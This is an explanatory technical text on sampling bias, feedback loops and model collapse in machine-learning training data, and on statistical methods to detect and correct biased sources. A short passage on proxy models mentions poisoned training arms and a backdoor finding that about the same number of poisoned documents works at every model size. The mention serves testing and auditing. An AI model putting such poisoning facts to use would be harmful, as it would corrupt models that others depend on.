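Researchers who study fairness in lending, policing and medicine have built simulations that run for many rounds. An early example is ML-fairness-gym, which Google released in 2020. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists ML-fairness-gym's four simulated settings: lending, college admissions, infectious disease control and deciding which sites to monitor for incidents.

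In the lending simulation, a bank lends to applicants whose credit scores exceed a threshold. Repaying a loan raises a person's score, and defaulting lowers it. Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, notes that an ordinary test set would be misleading because it includes repayment outcomes only for people who received loans.

The simulation also showed that a bank can approve the same share of creditworthy applicants from two groups in every round and still approve different shares over the whole period. Suppose it approves 50% of creditworthy applicants from both groups in year 1 and 90% in year 2. If one group has 100 such applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, 80% get a loan overall. If the other has 300 and then 100, only 60% do. According to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), later research has confirmed that fairness in every round may not produce fairness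 over the full period, and can even harm the disadvantaged group. A stability test should report subgroup results for each round and for all rounds together.

She and her colleagues varied the assumptions of such simulations to find out which ones matter. In their policing simulation, officers discover 80% to 100% of incidents near predicted crime hotspots but only 20% to 50% elsewhere, and the next prediction uses the incidents they discover. These rates are selection probabilities, and every recorded incident is real. Across 2,304 runs with 105 combinations of settings, the average unfairness score for the distribution of police between districts rose from 0.7% to 21.5%. The discovery rate outside the hotspots explained 69% of the variation in the maximum increase, and the rate inside them explained about 5%. Covering the city more evenly made the outcome fairer.

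In a simulation of opioid risk scores, the gap between men's and women's average scores grew from 0.25% to 2.86%. Nearly all of the variation came from which of two model types was used, so the same changes in the data can affect models very differently.

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) also simulates how loan applicants react. People whose group is often refused become less likely to apply, so the group gradually disappears from the data. When the lender had to approve creditworthy men and women at equal rates, 15% to 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. Nearly everyone received a loan under a rule that targeted the groups' wealth instead. Palit and colleagues argue that such questions need simulation because a real experiment would require lenders to use rules they expect to do harm.

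In these simulations, the model's own decisions change the later data, whereas the biased source in the basic test follows a fixed schedule. The simulation results therefore don't predict how much damage an outside source would do.

### Cost and small proxy models

An experiment with four arms, ten seeds and ten rounds after round 0 requires training 410 models, even if all arms share a starting model for each seed. Testing both ways of handling old data brings the total to 810. Training that many models is easy with logistic regression but infeasible with a large language model. Miller and Blume list the computation required for repeated retraining as a limitation of their own method, which needs only one round.

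If every model is trained from scratch, the tester doesn't have to simulate each round, because a model depends on what is in its training set and not on the round in which each document arrived. In the hand-worked example with replacement, rounds 1 to 5 differ only by chance. The tester can train models with the source at, say, 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the topic, draw a curve through the results, and use it to estimate the effect of any schedule. If old data accumulates, the curve also has to account for the growing training set. The tester does have to simulate the rounds in order if each model continues from the last one's parameters or if a model's outputs affect later data.

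Ten settings with two options each already give 1,024 combinations. A covering array, a method from software testing, can include every possible pair of options at least once in only 12 combinations, but it may miss effects that require three particular options together.

For language models, a small proxy model trained on less data is the practical choice. The smaller training set should preserve the source's share of documents on the topic, since the shift in the data depends on that share. The poisoned arm may instead need the original number of poisoned documents, because about the same number worked at every model size in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiment. Shrinking the data also makes it noisier. At a hundredth of its size, the starting set in the example would have 49 documents on topic T, and chance alone would typically move view A's share by about seven points.

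A small model may also understate the effect on a large one. In Waight and colleagues' tests of commercial models, the larger model from each company had a larger gap between its Chinese and English answers about China. Repeating the simulation at two or three model sizes would show whether the effect grows with size.

### What a simulated schedule cannot show

The tester invents the schedule, so the test can show what would happen if a source supplied 29% of the documents on a topic, but not whether any source does. She and colleagues make a similar point about their own simulations, which are meant to identify the assumptions that matter, not to predict outcomes.

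Real sources also differ from the rest of the data in more than one way. Selecting documents by viewpoint leaves their length, style and vocabulary largely unchanged. A state news agency's articles share a viewpoint, but they also share stock phrases and favourite subjects, and many are copied on other websites. Koh and colleagues warn that models that withstand artificial shifts may still fail on real ones. Drawing samples from the real source's archive makes the test more realistic, but the tester no longer knows exactly how those documents differ from the others.

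The starting data is another weak point. Akpinar and colleagues recommend using synthetic data unless the tester understands the biases in the real data very well. A reference set of web text is probably already biased, so the test can measure only the effect of adding more bias.

A fixed schedule also leaves out people's reactions. Publishers began to block AI crawlers after learning what the crawlers were for, and an adversary who noticed a correction could supply different documents. A tester can avoid some guesswork by replaying recorded changes, such as the decline of independent state media in English crawls. This makes the schedule realistic for the recorded period, but the next large change may come from a different source.

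## When the model's own outputs return as training data

In the basic stability test, the biased source follows a fixed schedule. Once a model is in use, it can become a source itself. People publish text it wrote and labels it suggested, and its decisions affect which events people record. This creates a *feedback loop*, in which a model's outputs or decisions influence the training data of later models.

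After correcting for the mistakes of AI detectors, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that in August 2026 about 24% of the pages in Common Crawl contained text that a language model had written or edited. Since January 2025 the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year, compared with 4.6 in the two years before. It ranges from 11.6% on the domains at the centre of the web's link network to 27.5% on those at its edge. These pages come from many models, so any one model's share is smaller.

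### The procedure

Taori and Hashimoto use the example of software that tags photographs. Some people tag their photos by hand, while others accept the software's suggestions, and the developer later collects both from the internet. The simulation has five steps:

1. Draw n₀ examples with human labels and train the first model on them.
2. Deploy the model.
3. Collect m new examples that people have labelled and k new examples that the latest model has labelled.
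4. Add both to all the old data, without marking which labels came from the model.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the whole collection, and return to step 2.

The photographs always come from the same distribution. The model can change the tags in the data but not what people photograph, which makes the loop simpler than most real ones.

A model's label can also be wrong, so this source of bias goes beyond sampling bias in the strict sense. But when people can't tell the right label from a picture, they can't spot the error in a single example, and the damage appears only in how often each label occurs.

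### Nurses and doctors

Suppose a collection contains pictures of women in hospital clothing, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. A model that always picks the more likely label will call every woman a nurse, while one that samples labels in proportion to the training data will call a random two-thirds of them nurses.

Suppose the collection starts with 3,000 pictures and grows by 1,000 each round. If half of the new labels come from the model that always picks the more likely label, each round adds about 833 pictures labeled "nurse", 333 by humans and 500 by the model. If the model supplies nine-tenths of the new labels, that total rises to about 967.

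| Round | Sampling model | Likelier label, k = m | Likelier label, k = 9m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| 10 | 66.7% | 79.5% | 89.7% |
| 30 | 66.7% | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| Limit | 66.7% | 83.3% | 96.7% |

The table shows the share of training pictures labeled "nurse". The sampling model preserves this share only on average, since chance can move it a little each round.

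The model that always answers "nurse" distorts the data, but it is also more accurate. It is right 67% of the time, while a model that samples its answers is right in only (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9 of cases, or 56%. A developer who chooses models by accuracy would therefore choose the one that distorts the data. A bias statistic would not reveal the loop either, because this model gives the same answer in every round, so a tester should also track the training data.

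### Consistent calibration

What matters in this example is how closely a model's outputs reproduce the frequencies in its training data. Taori and Hashimoto call a training method *consistently calibrated* with error δ if, on average over training sets and training runs,

|average of φ in the training data − average of φ in the model's outputs| ≤ δ,

where φ is the number behind the bias statistic, such as 1 for "nurse" and 0 for "doctor". The condition must hold for every possible way of labelling the same kind of inputs, because the labels in the training data drift as the loop runs.

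If the calibration error doesn't grow as the data set grows, the difference between the original human labels and the model's outputs never exceeds

[(m + k) / m] × δ.

To derive the factor, let b be how far the training data has drifted from the human labels. The model's outputs are then off by at most b + δ. New human labels have no drift, so the new data as a whole is off by at most [k / (m + k)] × (b + δ). The drift stops growing when this equals b, which gives b = (k/m) × δ. Adding the model's own error δ gives the bound.

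If people and the model label equally many examples, so that k = m, the bound is 2δ. If the model labels nine times as many as people do, the bound is 10δ. A calibration error of one percentage point can grow to at most two points in the first case and ten in the second, even if the loop runs forever. Without new human labels, m is zero and the bound no longer limits the error.

The bound is useful only if δ is small. The model that calls every woman a nurse has an error of at least 33 points, so at k = 9m the formula allows a shift of more than 300 points, which rules nothing out. The sampling model's average error is zero, so the loop adds no bias however many labels the model supplies.

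If 24% of new examples came from the model, (m + k)/m would be about 1.3. The ratio could be much higher for subjects people have written little about, just as one source can supply most of the text on a topic but only a small share of the whole training set.

### Three experiments

Taori and Hashimoto ran the loop on three tasks. In the two image tasks, the model supplied either 50% or 80% of the new labels, so the factor in the bound is 2 or 5.

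**Image classification.** The first task used an artificially enlarged version of the CIFAR-10 image dataset in which half the pictures showed dogs. The data grew from 50,000 to 500,000 pictures over 90 rounds. The share of pictures that the model labeled as dogs rose by only 0.3 percentage points when the model supplied half the new labels, and by 0.8 points when it supplied 80%. Accuracy improved by 2.4% and 1.6% respectively, because the models had more data to learn from.

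The classifiers always gave their top answer, like the model in the nurse example, yet the loop stayed stable. One probable reason is that a network that fits its training data almost perfectly also learns the random variation in the labels. If two-thirds of a group of similar training pictures have one label, the network's top answers for new pictures from that group tend to split in about the same proportion. Researchers call this *distributional generalization*. It is a conjecture with experimental support, and nobody has shown that it holds for language models.

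**Gender in visual role labelling.** In the second task, the model named the activity in a photograph and the people and objects involved. The researchers looked at activities for which 60% to 80% of the people in the data were women. Women made up 70% of the people in these pictures overall, but the first model labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds, the share rose to 95% when the model supplied half of the new labels and to 97% when it supplied 80%. In activities that mostly involved men, the share labelled as women fell below 10%.

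The initial error of 20 points was too large for the bound to be useful, since even a factor of 2 allows the share to pass 100%. Most of the final bias existed before the feedback loop began. Ordinary training on human labels had added 20 points, and feedback added another five to seven, with little room left for more.

**Text generation.** In the third task, GPT-2, a small early language model, completed sentences from a collection of partly toxic web text. It generated 80% of the new examples in each round. The researchers compared two ways of producing text. *Nucleus sampling* picks each word at random from the most likely candidates, in proportion to their probabilities. *Beam search* searches for the single most probable completion, much like always picking the more likely label.

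In the human text, 23% of completions were toxic, but the first models produced toxic text only 14.5% of the time. After 13 rounds of feedback, the rate was still 14.5% with nucleus sampling but had fallen to 11.5% with beam search. With beam search, feedback therefore increased the model's existing bias toward less toxic text.

Repetition showed a much bigger difference. The researchers measured it by counting quotation marks, which were common in repetitive outputs. With beam search, the average count more than doubled and exceeded the predicted bound. They had estimated δ from the first model alone, which can understate the error on later data.

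To stabilise beam search, they overfitted the model by training it for five times as many passes through the data. They expected that a model that had nearly memorised its training text would reproduce its frequencies, as the image classifiers had.

| Method | Quotation marks per output, first model | After 13 rounds | Five-word sequences copied from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2% |
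| Beam search | 2.5 | 5.7 | 11% |
| Beam search with overfitted model | About 0.6 | 0.8 | 25% |

Overfitting worked, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts new text, rose from 32 to 599, and a quarter of the model's five-word sequences were copies. Nucleus sampling was about as stable without these drawbacks, so the experiment is better evidence for the theory than for overfitting as a remedy.

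### Newer results on language models

Results from models larger than GPT-2, which dates from 2019, are mixed. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity. In each round, they then trained the original model on the latest version's outputs. They counted a trait as amplified if its score rose by at least 15 points, on a scale of up to 100, in the fourth round or later. This happened in only 12 of the 270 trials in which the models wrote free-form documents. In most trials the trait stayed level or faded.

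The exceptions were sensitive to small changes in the setup. In one chat experiment, optimism grew when the first training set had 24 examples but almost disappeared when it had 26. Models with amplified traits also tended to write incoherently, and the most optimistic one answered mostly in emojis.

Preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to favour one of them, gave a different result. Roe and colleagues always marked the latest model's answer as preferred, as if users liked whatever they had grown used to. Traits reliably grew stronger when each round continued from the previous model, but mostly did not when each round started again from the original. A consistent preference pushes the model in the same direction again each round, whereas plain training on a model's outputs mainly reproduces the traits it already has.

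Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, found that an existing social bias can grow without such a preference. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on professional biographies it had generated, and measured the gender gap in how well it recognised people's professions. In one version of the loop, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4 in five rounds. With another way of generating the biographies, it reached 18.8 in round 2 but later fell to 13.5.

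The researchers conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of a failing model appear. The first round supports this, since the gap score rose by about three points while the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.2 or 1.6 points, depending on the version. By round 5, however, the MMLU score had dropped from 42% to 32% in one version and 25% in the other. The model's perplexity kept improving, but this could be because they computed it on each round's own training text, and generated text is easier to predict. A developer who tested general knowledge would have noticed the decline fairly soon.

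*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which GPT-2's political bias also grew over repeated training, even after the researchers had controlled the general loss of quality. The results of Roe and colleagues are good evidence against the idea that any tendency will grow if a model learns from its own text, but they don't rule out slower growth in biases the model already has, because their 15-point threshold would miss a small, steady rise.

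### When decisions determine what anyone observes

A model can also distort its future training data without labelling or writing any of it. Its decisions can determine which repayments or crimes anyone records, as in the lending and policing simulations described earlier.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, built a simple model of this process. One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds a ball for each crime on record, in one colour for A and another for B. Each day has three steps:

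1. Draw a ball at random, and send the officer to the district of that colour.
2. With a probability equal to that district's true crime rate, the officer discovers a crime.
3. Return the ball, and add another of the same colour if the officer discovered a crime.

If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of patrols going to A still settles at a random level that depends on the starting records, so the equal rates can't be inferred from the urn. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split between 0% and 100% is equally likely.

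If the rates differ even slightly, the result is worse. Suppose the rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. With patrols split evenly, B supplies 11/21, or 52.4%, of the new records, which is B's correct share. But those records send more patrols to B. Once B gets 80% of the patrols, it supplies

(0.80 × 11) / (0.80 × 11 + 0.20 × 10) = 81.5%

of the new records. B's share of new records is always above its current share of patrols, so the process can stop only when B gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1. Every record along the way is accurate.

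The urn simulation was then run on data from Oakland, California, that earlier researchers had assembled to study PredPol, a commercial policing program. Estimated drug use in the two districts with the most recorded incidents would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the first, but the simulation eventually sent all of them there.

Residents' crime reports reduce the problem because they don't depend on patrols. They serve the same purpose as the m human labels in the image loop. If discovered and reported crimes have equal weight and both match the true rates, the urn formula gives B 53.6% of patrols in the example above, close to the correct 52.4%. This assumes that residents report crime equally well everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

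Their correction discards some of the discovered crimes. After an officer discovers a crime, the program draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball has the other district's colour. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the program discards 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. With equal crime rates, each district then supplies the same share of the possible records (0.9 × 0.1 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 for B). Weighting each record in inverse proportion to the number of patrols in its district has the same effect on average, and survey statisticians have long used such weights.

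With the correction, the urn settled near the true crime rates. In 300 simulations of one year each, PredPol's forecasts still fluctuated, but around the correct level. The correction discards a lot of data, keeping only 18% of discoveries when patrols are split 90 to 10 and the crime rates are equal. It also needs some patrols in every district, and it can't account for officers who overlook more crimes in one district than in another.

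### Performative stability

Mathematicians have a more general description of models that change the world they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues set it out in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that arises after someone deploys that model. *Repeated risk minimization* means training each new model on the data that the last one produced:

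θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θ_t).

A model θ* is *performatively stable* if it minimises the average loss on D(θ*), the data that results from its own use. Retraining it on that data would leave it unchanged.

Suppose a housing website publishes price forecasts, and each dollar in a forecast adds 50 cents to the sale price of a home that would otherwise sell for $100,000. If the site first forecasts $100,000, homes sell for $150,000. If it retrains on those sales and forecasts $150,000, the next homes sell for $175,000, and with further retraining the price approaches $200,000. At $200,000, the forecast matches the sale price and retraining no longer changes it, but homes sell for twice what they would have without the website.

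If each dollar in the forecast added $1.20 to the price, the sequence would grow without limit. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl) and the data doesn't react too strongly to the model. The remaining error then shrinks by a constant factor each round. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

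A neural network's loss is generally not a bowl-shaped function of its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this problem by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 survey, reports that repeated retraining can reach stability for neural networks too, and lists variants that slow the changes between rounds or protect under-represented groups.

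Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from the best available once one counts its effect on the data. In the policing urn, once every patrol goes to B, every new record comes from B and reinforces the decision to patrol there. A test of stability over time should therefore also compare the final model with the original reference set, since a bias statistic that has stopped changing may have settled at the wrong value.

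### Model collapse and the loss of rare cases

Repeated training on generated data can also remove rare cases, even if the model has no preference for common ones. Suppose 1% of cases are of a rare kind, and each new model learns only from 100 outputs of the previous one. The chance that none of those outputs shows the rare kind is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model that learns frequencies directly from its data would then give that kind a probability of zero, so neither it nor any later model would produce that kind again.

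This is one meaning of *model collapse*, a term that became widely known through a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. They studied loops in which each generation's data replaced the previous generation's. In the simplest case, each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the previous curve. The curve eventually shrinks to a single point, while its centre drifts away from the true average.

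Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the error stays bounded if developers keep the original data and add generated data to it. Each new batch makes up a smaller part of the pool, so random errors in later batches move the model less and less. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates a later formula for how much variance a bell curve loses. With 100 samples per round, the expected variance settles at 98% of its original value, and with ten samples per round it settles at 84%.

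Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that public alarm about collapse rested largely on experiments that unrealistically discarded all the old data. They reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse. In one well-known language model experiment, perplexity on real text levelled off 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, which counts as collapse under some of those definitions but not others. They still regard the loss of rare data as a real threat.

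In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (November 2026), Turgeman and Tirer analyse a developer who keeps all the old data and adds a mixture of real and generated samples each round, without knowing which are which. They prove that, for bell curves, the model converges to the true distribution if any fixed share of the new data is real, however small. The share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough.

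But convergence can be too slow to matter. If less than half of the new data is generated, the error falls about as fast as with real data alone. Above half, it slows down sharply:

| Generated share of new data | Extra data needed to halve the squared error of the average |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2 times as much |
| 90% | 32 times as much |
| 99% | About 10¹⁵ times as much |
| 100% | The error never disappears |

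Experiments with an image generator mostly followed the same pattern, but when a large share of the training data was generated, the images eventually stopped improving. Visokay and colleagues found a generated share of 24% on the web as a whole, which is still well below half, though the share among newly written pages is probably higher.

The proof assumes that each model samples faithfully from the distribution it has learned, so its errors are random and can average out. If every model is biased by δ in the same direction, as in the loop with image labels, the errors add up and more data doesn't cancel them.

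Biased selection of generated samples is another danger. Qiao and colleagues consider an institution, such as a hospital, that keeps only the samples most like its own small reference set of real ones. They prove that variety then shrinks to nothing, even if the institution keeps all its old data. In a test with ten institutions that each held a skewed part of CIFAR-10, two of three common selection methods produced worse images after ten rounds than random selection did. Combining the ten reference sets without sharing the raw images gave clearly better results. Neither the proof nor the test included fresh real data in later rounds, so they don't contradict Turgeman and Tirer.

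The usual subgroup counts can miss this kind of loss. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained an image generator on a mix of real pictures of clothing and accessories and slightly distorted outputs of the previous model. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags. But the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share, and pictures from other categories that had drifted enough to be classified as bags made up part of the shortfall.

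Fresh real data is the most dependable protection in these studies, but it isn't equally available. *Position* (2026), a paper about communities with little data, argues that collecting more real data helps only those who can pay for it. In a language with few writers, people may produce too little new text each year to match the amount that models generate.

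## Detecting and correcting a biased source

Many defences against data poisoning search for corrupted training samples, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes. A biased source supplies no corrupted samples, so an inspector has to look at the proportion of its documents that take each view. Suppose 95% of source S's documents on topic T take view A, while a balanced source would have 50%. A single document that takes view A is very weak evidence of bias, because it is only 1.9 times as likely under S's mix as under a balanced one. If 19 out of 20 documents take view A, that result is about 20,000 times as likely under S's mix.

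### Comparing a source with a reference

To test a source, an auditor draws a random sample from it and another from the reference, sorts both into the same categories and compares the counts. The categories can be topics, labels, subgroups or combinations of these. Combinations matter because a clinic could record the right number of older patients but choose mostly ill ones, which a comparison by age alone would miss.

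Pearson's chi-squared test is a simple way to compare the counts. Suppose the auditor reads 200 documents on topic T from each side:

| | View A | Other views | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Reference | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Expected in each row if the mix is the same | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The test adds up the squared differences between the observed counts O and the expected counts E, each divided by E:

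X² = Σ (O − E)² / E = 10²/110 + 10²/90 + 10²/110 + 10²/90 = 4.04.

With two categories, chance alone gives a chi-squared value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a ten-point difference is just large enough to count as evidence of bias in samples of this size.

Smaller shifts need far more documents. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives a formula for the case where the reference share p₀ is known exactly. To detect a source whose true share is p₁, the auditor needs

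N = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.28 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

documents. The 1.96 allows a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of noticing a real shift.

| Shift from a reference share of 50% | Documents needed from the source |
|---|---|
| 13 points | 150 |
| 5 points | 1,050 |
| 2 points | 6,600 |
| 1 point | 26,300 |

If the reference is also only a sample, the auditor needs about twice as many documents from each side.

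*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) measured how well such tests work on two collections of small images. Some trials altered images, while others removed 10%, 50% or 100% of one of the ten categories without altering the rest. The best method compared a trained classifier's outputs on the two samples. It detected the missing images in 7% of trials with 200 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. When images were moderately rotated, shifted and zoomed, it detected the change in 70% of trials with 200 images. Part of the difference comes from the size of the changes, since removing a tenth of one category changes the overall mix by only about one percentage point.

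An auditor who runs many tests also has to guard against false alarms. Testing 100 sources on 50 topics takes 5,000 comparisons, and at the 5% level about 250 would raise an alarm even if no source were biased. The Bonferroni correction, which Rabanser and colleagues use, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 5,000 tests, this roughly triples the number of documents needed for each comparison.

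A real difference can also be harmless. The same study found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes slant differently in the two sets, but this did not hurt the classifier. An auditor should therefore decide beforehand how large a shift matters, and report the size of the observed shift along with the test result. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that their methods do not defend against worst-case attacks. An adversary who knows the categories can match the reference on all of them and skew something else.

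### Searching for the affected subgroup

Sometimes the auditor doesn't know which subgroup to test. Ravishankar and colleagues search for it by applying a method called Bias Scan to the trained model's predictions. Bias Scan searches combinations of recorded traits, such as sex, race and age, for the subgroup whose predicted risks most exceed the real outcomes.

A test of the scan used the COMPAS records of 7,214 defendants and over-sampled women who had reoffended. Once the injected bias passed a threshold calculated in advance, the scan identified almost exactly the right group. It did worse when the bias was confined to white women and the model was a logistic regression. The regression had one term for sex and another for race, so it spread the bias over all women and all white people, and the group the scan identified overlapped with the true group by only about 40%. Adding a term for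 white women fixed this.

The scan needs unbiased test data. The researchers had this when they injected the bias themselves, but for New York's stop-and-frisk records they had to construct a reference. They used the circumstances of each stop to estimate the chance that police would find a weapon, then kept only stops with a chance of at least 10%. These made up 4.8% of 760,489 stops but accounted for 46% of the weapons found. People who were neither Black nor Hispanic made up 23% of those stopped in this reference, compared with 9% in the full records. Ravishankar and colleagues call the reference "less biased" rather than unbiased, because it still depends on where the police chose to patrol.

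### Tracking shares and leaving a source out

A developer can track each source's share of the data from round to round, as Li and colleagues did by matching web addresses in each crawl. It helps to do this for each topic and to record document counts as well as percentages. Developers need the counts to tell whether a source's share doubled because it published more or because other sources left.

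The most direct way to test a source's effect on a model is to retrain the model without that source and compare the answers. With 20 sources and five random seeds, this takes 105 training runs, five of them with all sources. For a large language model, this is feasible only with small proxy models.

Removing one source at a time can also miss sources that resemble each other. Suppose the example also includes a second source, identical in size and slant to S, which brings view A's share of documents on T to 70%. Removing either source lowers that share by 7 points, but removing both lowers it by 20. A developer should therefore also test removing groups of sources that share an owner or much of their text.

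*Data attribution* methods try to estimate these effects without retraining. One family, called influence functions, calculates how a bias statistic B would change if a training sample z had slightly more weight ε:

dB/dε = −∇Bᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the direction in which the sample pushes the model's parameters, H⁻¹ converts that push into the change in the trained model, and ∇B converts that change into the effect on the model's answers. H describes the curvature of the training loss and has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 13 billion parameters, it would have about 1.7 × 10²⁰ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

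Even an exact attribution calculation describes only the effect of a small change in a source's weight. In the example with S alone, the rate at which view A's share rises with S's weight suggests that removing S would lower the share by 9 points, but the true drop is 13. Attribution is therefore more useful for ranking sources than for measuring the effect of a large one. For commercial models, outsiders must rely on weaker evidence, such as the phrase-completion tests by Waight and colleagues.

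### Importance weighting

If the selection probabilities are known, a developer can correct the bias by arithmetic. The collected data follow q(z) = s(z) p(z) / S, where S is now the average selection probability. Solving for the target distribution gives

p(z) = [S / s(z)] × q(z).

A weight of w(z) = S / s(z) on each sample therefore restores the target average of any quantity g:

Σ q(z) w(z) g(z) = Σ p(z) g(z).

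The same holds if g is the model's error on each sample, so training on the weighted errors optimizes the model for the right population. Cortes and colleagues point out that S doesn't affect the result because it is the same for every sample, so a weight of 1 / s(z) is enough.

The clinic recorded 20% of its older patients and 10% of its younger ones, which makes the weights 5 and 10:

| | Records | Ill | Weight | Weighted records | Weighted ill |
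|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | 600 | 120 | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Under 65 | 700 | 35 | 10 | 7,000 | 350 |
| Total | 1,300 | 155 | | 10,000 | 950 |

Weighting lowers the estimated illness rate from 11.9% to 9.5%, the true figure for the district. It also slightly reduces precision, since the 1,300 weighted records are equivalent to about 1,180 equally weighted ones by the formula (Σw)² / Σw².

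Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, tested weighting as a correction for selection bias on records of charity donations, which averaged 15.62. She kept each low-income person with probability 0.3 and each high-income person with probability 0.9, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. The unweighted averages were consistently too high. The weighted averages had a mean of 15.62, though they varied slightly more from draw to draw.

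Some models barely need weighting to correct for a biased sample. Zadrozny sampled census records so that people under 30 were nine times as likely to be included. As the sample grew, a logistic regression trained on the biased data came closer to one trained on unbiased data. Naive Bayes, a simpler method, got worse. But a biased test set gives a misleading score for either model, so Zadrozny argues that weighting matters more in evaluation than in training.

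Selection probabilities usually have to be estimated. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) notes that this requires outside information about the population, from a census or a random sample. Cortes and colleagues divided the data into groups of similar cases and compared the number of training examples in each group with the number in the full population. Weights based on these counts reduced the model's error on all nine data sets they tested. Kernel mean matching, a more elaborate method, increased the error on four of the nine. The researchers had picked selection patterns for which perfect weights helped a lot, so typical gains are probably smaller.

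### Where weighting fails

Reweighting cannot correct for the absence of cases that had no chance of selection. If a clinic records nobody under 65, researchers can either collect data on younger patients or limit their claims to patients 65 and older.

A tiny chance of selection is almost as bad. Suppose the clinic records 20% of its older patients but only one in 1,000 younger ones. It then has 600 older records with a weight of 5 and seven younger ones with a weight of 1,000. These 607 records give an estimate about as precise as 14 equally weighted ones would. About seven times in ten, none of the seven younger patients will be ill, and the estimated illness rate for the district will be about 6%. If one is ill, the estimate rises to 16%. The estimates average out to the correct rate of 9.5%, but any single one is nearly useless.

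*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri) shows the same problem in training. In one simulation, the training data covered a much narrower range than the target population, and a few extreme examples with huge weights dominated the rest. The weighted model still had an error rate near 50% after 5,000 examples. Training succeeded when the range was only moderately narrower than the target population's.

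Developers often respond by capping the weights, but Cortes, Mansour and Mohri warn that this may not improve results. With a cap of 100, the clinic's records are worth about 160 equally weighted ones instead of 14, but the estimated illness rate averages 17%, not much better than the 20% without weights. *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (Liu and Ziebart, 2014) proposes training for the worst case instead of relying on extreme weights. This is more cautious, but it can't supply the missing information either.

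Weights also fail when selection depends on a trait that nobody recorded. If doctors enter patients who seem worried, and the database has no column for worry, reweighting by age will not remove the bias. Zadrozny concludes that when selection depends on both features and labels, a model can't learn the true relationship unless the traits that control selection are available for all cases, including those left out.

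Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, found a way around this for one kind of problem. Researchers observe women's wages only if the women have jobs, and the same hidden traits may affect both wages and the decision to work. Heckman's method first estimates each woman's chance of working from data on working and non-working women. It then adds a term to the wage equation for the average effect of the hidden traits among those who work:

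λ = φ(c) / Φ(c),

where Φ(c) is the estimated chance of working, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. λ is 0.80 for a woman with a 50% chance of working and 0.20 for one with a 90% chance, so the correction is largest for the people least likely to appear in the data. It relies on the hidden traits following a bell curve, which the wage data alone cannot confirm.

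A plausible set of weights can leave most of a sample's bias uncorrected. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines tests of whether a language model's answers follow from its written reasoning. These tests often include only problems that the model solved correctly. In the paper, this selection overstated the result by about 7 points, and weighting the problems by their number of reasoning steps removed only 23% to 34% of the error. The number of steps is probably one of many reasons why a model gets a problem right.

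*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that importance weights affect a neural network early in training, but that their effect fades if the network can classify all its training examples correctly. Penalising large parameters restored part of the effect, but nobody knows in advance how strong the penalty should be. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a mathematical explanation. A language model can't predict most of its training text perfectly, so the effect of importance weights may last longer in pretraining than in fine-tuning on a small set of examples.

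### Caps, targeted collection and robust training

Capping each source's share of the documents on a topic doesn't require knowing selection probabilities. If the cap is a fraction c, no single source can shift the balance of views by more than c. With a cap of 5%, S could supply only about 260 of its 2,000 documents on topic T, and view A's share would fall from 63% to 52%.

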